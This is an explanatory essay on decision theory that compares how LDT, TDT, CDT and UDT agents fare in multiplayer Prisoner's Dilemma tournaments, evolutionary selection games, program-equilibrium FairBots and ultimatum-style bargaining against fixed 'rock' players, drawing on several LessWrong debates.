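Randomising doesn't help. If each linked player cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected total is *m* + *r* + *p*(*m* − *r*). This rises with *p* when *m* is greater than *r* and falls when *m* is less than *r*, so the best value of *p* is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If *m* equals *r*, every value of *p* gives the same expected total.

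### The same act with different consequences

Yudkowsky notes that the agents in the original comparison face slightly different opponents. The CDT agent plays 99 LDT agents, but each LDT agent plays 98 LDT agents and the CDT agent. He therefore imagines one open seat in a tournament with 98 LDT agents. An LDT agent in this seat cooperates and earns 196, while a CDT agent defects and earns 294.

Another comment proposed using the same opponents whoever takes the seat, such as one CDT agent and 100 LDT agents. A CDT agent would still earn more against them, 301 compared with 200 for an LDT agent.

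The tournament satisfies the definition of a fair problem if the other players don't know who is in the seat. The player's total then depends only on whether they cooperate or defect, not on how they decide. Yudkowsky still thinks an LDT agent could call the tournament unfair. An LDT agent in the seat faces 98 opponents who will mirror its choice, while a CDT agent there faces 98 who won't.

He illustrates this with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago, Omega worked out whether the LDT procedure returns "pick it up" in this situation, and would have bombed an orphanage if it did. An LDT agent leaves the bill. A CDT agent takes it and says the LDT agent had the same opportunity, since Omega has already gone. The LDT agent disagrees, because the CDT agent could take the $20 without consequence, while an LDT agent picking it up would have meant a bombed orphanage.

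The LDT agent is right about what would have happened if its procedure had returned a different answer. But LDT tells its followers to leave the bill, so Omega bombed nothing. Anyone who now picks up the bill gains $20. As in drnickbone's Problem 1, players who act alike get the same result, so an LDT agent would need a narrower definition of fairness to call the game unfair.

Such a definition would easily exclude the orphanage story, since Omega wrote LDT into its plans. The tournament is harder to exclude because its rules don't mention LDT and the outsider could turn up by accident. In one version that circulated on LessWrong, the outsider is born into a population of TDT agents and looks like everyone else, but a random mutation makes him use CDT. An LDT agent who complained about having too many opponents like itself would be complaining about the conditions in which it does best. A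 hundred LDT agents earn 198 each in such a tournament, while a hundred CDT agents earn 99 each.

Yudkowsky concedes part of the argument. LDT's supporters had claimed that it wins on every fair problem that CDT wins on, and on others, so switching from CDT loses nothing. One problem that CDT agents consider fair and in which they end up richer would refute this. He accepts that even the orphanage story seems to refute the claim "technically", and that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could earn more.

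### If everyone became an outsider

His other reply is that CDT deserves no credit for the 297 points. Suppose an agent called LDT-Prime takes the CDT agent's place. Its algorithm differs from LDT's just enough that it doesn't see its choice as linked to the others', much as TDT-prime differed from TDT in the box game. LDT-Prime also defects and earns 297, but unlike the CDT agent, it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

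This seems correct as far as it goes. A program that always defects, with no theory behind it, would also earn 297. But the reply raises the question of why the other 99 players shouldn't also use LDT-Prime or some variant of it. The table shows each player's total as the number of unlinked defectors grows, assuming the linked players know how many there are.

| Outsiders among the 100 | Each linked player gets | Each outsider gets |
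|---|---|---|
| **0** | 198 | – |
| **1** | 196 | 297 |
| **10** | 178 | 279 |
| **25** | 148 | 249 |
| **49** | 100 | 201 |
| **50 or more** | 99 | 99 |

A linked player who becomes an outsider gains one point in each of its 99 games but lowers each opponent's score by two. Individual players continue to benefit from leaving until there are 49 outsiders. The next player to leave would drop from 100 points to 99, because the remaining linked players would no longer outnumber the outsiders they face and would stop cooperating. The 49 existing outsiders would drop from 201 points to 99. If all hundred players ran variants that considered themselves unlinked, each would earn half of what a hundred linked players earn.

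An LDT agent can't easily turn itself into LDT-Prime either. If it did, the agents linked to it would do the same, as with a TDT player that rewrites itself in the box game, and they would all defect. An agent can benefit only from a difference it already has, like the child's mutation.

The linked players would still all cooperate if they were numbered, as numbered twins do. Under a policy where only number 7 defects, that player would gain 99 points, but the other 98 linked players would lose 196 in total.

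Dai posed an earlier version of the puzzle in 2009, in which a designer chooses whether to send in an outsider. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. The designer submits a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and its opponent gets nothing.

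Suppose the designer submits a CDT agent. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing the other one or the CDT agent. Cooperating averages 2.5 for each of them and defecting averages 1, so both cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever it plays. A TDT agent would get only 5. Dai concluded that the designer should submit a CDT agent, even if the designer follows TDT. This was awkward for TDT because its followers shouldn't need to replace themselves.

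One respondent asked how Omega's two AIs came to exist if sensible designers always submit CDT agents. If three designers reasoned this way, their three agents would earn 1 a game instead of 5. But this reply depends on the designers being linked, and Dai's story has only one designer.

Another reply was that Omega's AIs could adopt a policy of defecting whenever the third program is a CDT agent. The designer would then expect 1 point from a CDT agent and 5 from a TDT agent, and would submit the TDT agent. But the AIs would lose an average of 1.5 points a game by carrying out this threat, so a designer determined to submit a CDT agent could hope that they would back down. Each side would want the other to adapt to its policy, and neither Dai nor TDT's supporters had a theory of which side would succeed.

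### Earning the most and earning more than others

Sevilla Molina couldn't see how the LDT agents lose Dai's tournament. They earn far more by cooperating than they would by defecting, and 99 CDT agents in their place would earn only 99 each. The LDT agents would be losing only if the aim were to finish ahead of the CDT agent. In a version with that aim, an LDT agent would receive 1 for outscoring the CDT agent and 0 otherwise. Sevilla Molina called this version rigged because no deterministic strategy could win it, and added that CDT agents in the same position couldn't win it either.

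In a tournament of a hundred players, anyone who always defects finishes exactly 101 points ahead of anyone who always cooperates, however many there are of each. A group can at best tie with a constant defector, by defecting as well.

Defecting would lower each linked player's score by 97 points and the outsider's by 198. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the agent's goals, as it does for the TDT player that refuses to be outperformed in Problem 1. But it would be inconsistent to give agents the goal of earning points and then call them irrational for finishing second.

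Relative success can still matter to an agent that doesn't value it for its own sake. If the outsider could use its extra points to take over the world after the tournament, the other players would have good reason to keep its score down. The same is true if scores determine who takes part in later rounds.

### When scores determine who plays next

The LessWrong user orthonormal studied this situation in *Decision Theory Paradox* (August 2011). Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories and shows them each other's code. Each privately cooperates or defects. Defecting gives the player two children, while cooperating instead gives three children to each of the other two players. Children follow the same decision theory as their parent. The parents don't return to the population, and each agent cares only about how many children it has.

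Suppose the population consists of TDT agents and DefectBots, which always defect. A TDT agent expects the following numbers of children, given that any other TDT agent in the trio acts as it does.

| The other two players | If TDT agents cooperate | If TDT agents defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Two TDT agents** | 6 | 2 |
| **One TDT agent, one DefectBot** | 3 | 2 |
| **Two DefectBots** | 0 | 2 |

TDT agents therefore cooperate whenever they have at least one partner of their own kind. A DefectBot that meets two of them receives three children from each and two from its own defection, which makes eight. If TDT agents make up a share *x* of the population, the averages are

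TDT agent: 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*)²

DefectBot: 2 + 6*x*²

The TDT agents' lead is 2*x*(1 − 2*x*), which is positive when they are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority. Their share settles at one half. At that point everyone has 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population of TDT agents alone. (The post puts the TDT agents' rate at under 30% of what it would be without DefectBots, but these payoffs give 58%.)

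Other payoffs make the result worse for TDT. If a defector gets 200 children and a cooperator gives 201 to each of the others, TDT agents still cooperate when they have one partner of their own kind, because 201 is more than 200. DefectBots then come to outnumber them 100 to 1.

*CliqueBots* do better than both. They cooperate only if the other two players are also CliqueBots, so they never support a free-rider. Like DefectBots, they also profit when they play two TDT agents, because that pair cooperates. If CliqueBots make up a share *c* of the population, each has 4*c*² more children on average than a DefectBot. According to orthonormal, they eventually crowd out both other types, whatever the initial mix.

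The post presents this as a paradox because the TDT agents lose a game that looks fair. Several commenters spotted the answer, which orthonormal confirmed a week later in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. The agents wanted as many immediate children as possible and got them, but orthonormal had judged them by their descendants' share of the population, which they didn't care about.

TDT agents that care about distant descendants instead cooperate only when both partners are TDT agents, so DefectBots always have two children and TDT agents average 2 + 4*x*². When the population is evenly split, this gives a TDT agent 3 children instead of 3.5. But its descendants multiply faster than the DefectBots, and their average approaches 6 as the DefectBots disappear. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the agents care enough about later generations and don't expect Omega to stop the game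 soon. If the rewards were something other than children, there would be no later generations of free-riders, and the original strategy would remain the best one.

These farsighted agents have at least an even chance against CliqueBots. They can also do better in more varied populations, because they can cooperate with agents that use other suitable decision theories, while CliqueBots cooperate only with each other.

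However, no strategy is safe in every population. One commenter gave a short proof using two types of CliqueBot, A and B, each of which cooperates only with its own type. A newcomer must be an A to do well among As and a B to do well among Bs, and no program can be both. This resembles Fallenstein's theorem that every modal theory fails some fair problem, but here the other players create the difficulty simply by cooperating only with their own type.

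### Players who can read each other's code

In the three-player game, the TDT agents could read the DefectBots' code but still let them free-ride, because each act of cooperation benefited both other players. When agents play in pairs, they can treat each opponent separately, so reading code protects them much better.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

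Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their maximum proof length is large enough. This is less obvious, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Andrew Critch, the paper's author, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this wrong at first.

Löb's theorem explains why. Let *p* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of *p*, both programs would find it and cooperate, so *p* would be true. This implication is provable from their code, so by Löb's theorem *p* itself is provable, and both programs find the proof. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, so Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for this limit.

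The programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if both can search far enough. They can differ, and even be written in different programming languages, so they are much less fragile than IsMeBot, which needs an exact copy.

If the 99 linked players in Dai's tournament were FairBots and all players could read each other's code, the FairBots would cooperate with each other and defect against the outsider. Each FairBot would earn 98 × 2 + 1 = 197, and the outsider would earn 99. An LDT-Prime that defected would do no better, but one that provably cooperated with FairBots would earn 198.

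Reading a program's code helps the players only if they know when they are playing against that program. In Dai's game with the paperclip and staple AIs, Omega shows them the third program but doesn't tell them when they are facing it. If Omega told them, they could cooperate with each other and defect against a CDT agent. The designer would then earn 1 per game by submitting a CDT agent and 5 by submitting a TDT agent.

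## Dividing ten dollars with a copy of oneself

Two FairBots can settle on cooperating because the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. Players dividing a sum of money have many such outcomes and disagree about which is best. Christopher King uses such a game in a LessWrong post, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, to argue that every agent does worse than some other agent in some game.

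In the *symmetrical ultimatum game*, each of two players names a whole number of dollars, at least one. If the numbers add up to ten or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Each player knows who the other is and may be able to predict what the other will ask for.

A CDT player does badly against an LDT opponent because it treats the opponent's number as fixed and asks for whatever is left. The LDT opponent foresees this and asks for $9, so the CDT player gets $1.

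An LDT player does better against an LDT opponent, but it can't average more than $5. Both players run the same procedure in the same position, so they must win the same amount on average, and they can't win more than $10 between them. This limit holds whatever the details of LDT, even if the players toss coins. They reach it if both ask for $5.

Suppose the LDT opponent faces a rock with "$9" painted on it, which counts as a player that always asks for $9. The opponent can't change the number, so it asks for $1 and the rock gets $9. King concludes that if being rational means winning, the rock is more rational than LDT in this game.

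### Two games for any agent

The argument extends to any agent X. It depends on what X does when it meets the $9 rock.

- **X always asks for $1.** In the game against X, the rock gets $9, while X can average at most $5 against its own copy.
- **X sometimes asks for more than $1.** In the game against the rock, X gets nothing whenever it asks for more, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time.

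The size of the loss depends on how often X yields. If X asks for $1 with probability *y* when it meets the $9 rock, the rock averages 9*y* dollars and X averages *y* dollars.

| How often X yields to the $9 rock | $9 rock gets against X | X gets against X, at most | X gets against the $9 rock | $1 rock gets against the $9 rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | $9.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
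| **80%** | $7.20 | $5.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| **55%** | $4.95 | $5.00 | $0.55 | $1.00 |
| **Never** | $0 | $5.00 | $0 | $1.00 |

X has to yield every time to earn as much as the $1 rock. To be sure of earning at least as much as the $9 rock in the game against X, it can yield at most five times in nine. No agent can do both. An agent that always yields earns at least $4 less than the $9 rock, while one that yields 55% of the time earns only 45 cents less than the $1 rock.

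### Yielding some of the time

An agent might have a good reason to accept the smaller loss. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses the standard version, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who can predict this will offer $1. If the responder rejects everything below the $5 it considers fair, it gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair.

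Yudkowsky suggests a compromise. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The fraction alone would give the proposer exactly $5 on average, however much it kept. The exponent lowers the probability slightly, so a proposer who keeps more earns a little less.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
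|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$6** | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| **$7** | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| **$8** | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| **$9** | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The same rule works in King's game. A player that predicts a demand of $9 asks for $1 about 55% of the time and for more otherwise, so nobody can gain by demanding $9 instead of $5. But because the player no longer always yields to a $9 rock, it earns less on average against that rock than the $1 rock does.

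The rule keeps rocks from spreading through a population. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, ask for $5 from their own kind, and always yield to $9 rocks. A few rocks among them would average nearly $9 each. If successful types became more common, rocks would spread until they made up 80% of the population, where everyone would average $1.80. If the agents yielded to rocks only 55% of the time, rocks would always earn less than the agents, even when rocks were rare.

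The rule wastes money, because the players sometimes leave with nothing when they could have divided $10. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can always avoid such waste while also giving the players no reason to lie about what they want. Nobody has derived the rule from LDT. Yudkowsky offers it informally and assumes that the players have some idea of a fair share.

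### Becoming a rock

$9 rocks do well against agents that yield, but King thinks a player that tried to become one would fail, because only "a truly natural $9 rock can win." An LDT opponent would refuse to yield to a player that read his argument and then committed itself to asking for $9, or to a robot that the player built for the purpose.

Yudkowsky draws the same distinction. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair", since the size of the harvest doesn't depend on how farmers respond. But an agent that meets a robot designed to demand $9 should give in at most 55% of the time, because if it always gave in to simple programs, its opponents would turn themselves into simple programs.

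People also seem to care about the source of an offer. In the experiments that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted only 27% of $2 offers, but were far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter had forbidden the proposer to offer more.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that refusing a designed rock is aimed at the earlier decision to create it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a *commitment race* is a contest to make a binding demand before the other side does.) Refusing doesn't change the rock itself, any more than it changes a field. But whoever made the rock did so because they expected opponents to yield, so a policy of refusing removes the reason for making it. The FDT agent refuses to pay its blackmailer for the same reason, even after the letter has arrived.

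The maker could hide where the rock came from. But the commenter argued that if most of the rocks that turned up were disguised demands, players would learn to suspect all rocks, and the disguise would stop working. Natural rocks would then win less too.

The 2025 post describes a harder problem. Suppose a player makes an exception for opponents that turned themselves into rocks before they could learn how it treats such rocks. The exception gains the player $1 from each of them and seems to encourage nobody, because it excludes anyone who acted in the expectation of it. Yet if players make this exception, opponents can profit by turning into rocks without knowing that it is profitable, and the race to commit begins again. The post calls this a "potentially fatal flaw" in its argument that commitment races are easy to avoid. One possible answer is that the exception does encourage such opponents,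 because even a simple mind may share some of the reasoning that leads a more complex one to make it. The post's author was unsure whether this was enough.

### Whether the rock's win counts

One commenter on King's post objected that the game is unfair. If the opponent yields to rocks but not to agents that demand the same amount, the payoff depends on the player's procedure as well as its action. The commenter compared this to a game that pays only alphabetising agents.

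The objection holds for an opponent that considers where a demand came from, since that opponent gives a natural rock $9 and usually gives a designed one nothing. It doesn't hold for the game against the rock. Anyone who asks the rock for $1 gets $1 and anyone who asks for more gets nothing, so an agent that sometimes refuses a rock it knows to be natural loses a fair game. The easiest agent to defend therefore always yields to natural rocks and often refuses designed ones. Only natural rocks can do better than this agent in the game against a copy of it, and its defenders can call that game unfair.

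King replied that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents. He compared the commenter's position to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it could beat all the tortoises. If we accept only certain problems, and accept an agent only if playing against it is one of them, then the argument about X works for every agent we accept. King added that, in practice, anyone who follows a decision theory should expect to meet others who follow it.

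The commenter agreed that playing against one's own copy is a reasonable problem, but pointed out that $9 rocks get nothing, because each faces another $9 rock. LDT agents probably get $5. King changes the player but keeps the same opponent, while the commenter changes both. The same choice arises in Dai's tournament, where it also determines which theory does better. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only King's bears on whether an agent can always do at least as well as anyone else would in its place.

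Another commenter denied that doing better in a particular case makes an agent more rational, since by that standard it would be rational to buy whichever lottery ticket happens to win. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody knows the winning ticket in advance, whereas anyone can predict that the rock will get $9. But this prediction doesn't help a player, because a player that became a rock because rocks win would be a designed rock, and its opponent would refuse it.

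King replied to the lottery comparison by saying that he assumes the LDT agent knows what the game is and whom it faces. The commenter thought he was assuming something much stranger. A rock has no preferences, so it gains nothing by winning. If somebody painted the number on the rock and put it there to manipulate the LDT agent, that person is the real opponent, and the game began with their decision. The point about a hidden person doesn't apply to a natural rock, and we can easily avoid the point about preferences by replacing the rock with a creature that likes money but was born with a fixed habit of asking for $9, much like the mutant CDT agent born among TDT agents.

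King argues against the belief that an LDT agent never regrets its decision theory because it can always copy whatever a better theory would do. In this game, copying the rock fails because the opponent knows that the agent had a choice. King still suspects that LDT is the best theory so far, but he concludes that people may need another definition of rationality, and he mentions the option of defining it as following LDT. This would protect LDT from the objection, but it would mean giving up the idea that rational agents are the ones who win.

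### Two agents that refuse to be bullied

Exact copies can easily reach King's bound of $5 by both asking for half. Agents that follow the same theory without being copies may do much worse. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses this problem.

UDT has an advantage over agents that predict their opponent and then choose the best reply, because a UDT agent in effect chooses before such an opponent does, even if they act at the same moment. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A UDT agent can adopt a policy of driving straight, and its opponent, predicting this, will swerve. It can also adopt a policy of ignoring bullies, which gives other agents no reason to bully it.

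When two UDT agents meet, neither can choose before the other. Demski compares this to each writing a decision on a slip of paper without seeing the other's. Each agent wants to set its policy early, so that the other has to respond to it, but also wants to know how the other will respond. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which the agents have less time to make a harder choice, because a policy is more complicated than a single action.

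UDT works well for copies because they share initial beliefs and so choose the same policy. Separate UDT agents may have different initial beliefs, and ignoring what they have learned since doesn't make those beliefs agree. In King's game, each might expect the other to settle for $4. Both would then ask for $6 and get nothing. Demski thinks that players usually have to learn from experience what to expect of each other, but UDT chooses its policy without using that experience. Learning doesn't fully solve the problem either, since players who learn through repeated play can settle into bad habits.

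Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help. In the comments, one reader described a version of UDT that plays Chicken by searching for proofs and swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another asked how a human should play against such an agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human. The answer was to drive straight, because the agent would predict this and swerve, so its ability to predict the human would make it lose.

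Another reader suggested that no player can be the best against all opponents in a multiplayer game. King's game provides a short proof. The only good reply to an opponent that always asks for $9 is to ask for $1, while the best reply to one that always asks for $1 is to ask for $9. A player that can recognise its opponent can choose the right reply to each, but it must then decide how to play against an opponent that recognises it in return.

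If players can't rule out incompatible demands, they can try to limit the damage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes two players who each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment. Suppose both claim 51%. Under the post's rule, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each player's final share *x* therefore satisfies

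*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*)

which gives 47% each. The further penalty is there because otherwise a player could claim 70% at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who claims only 30%. Under the same rule, two players who each claimed 60% would end up with 20%, and two who each claimed two-thirds would get nothing. In King's game, by contrast, the players get nothing if their claims exceed the total by a single dollar.
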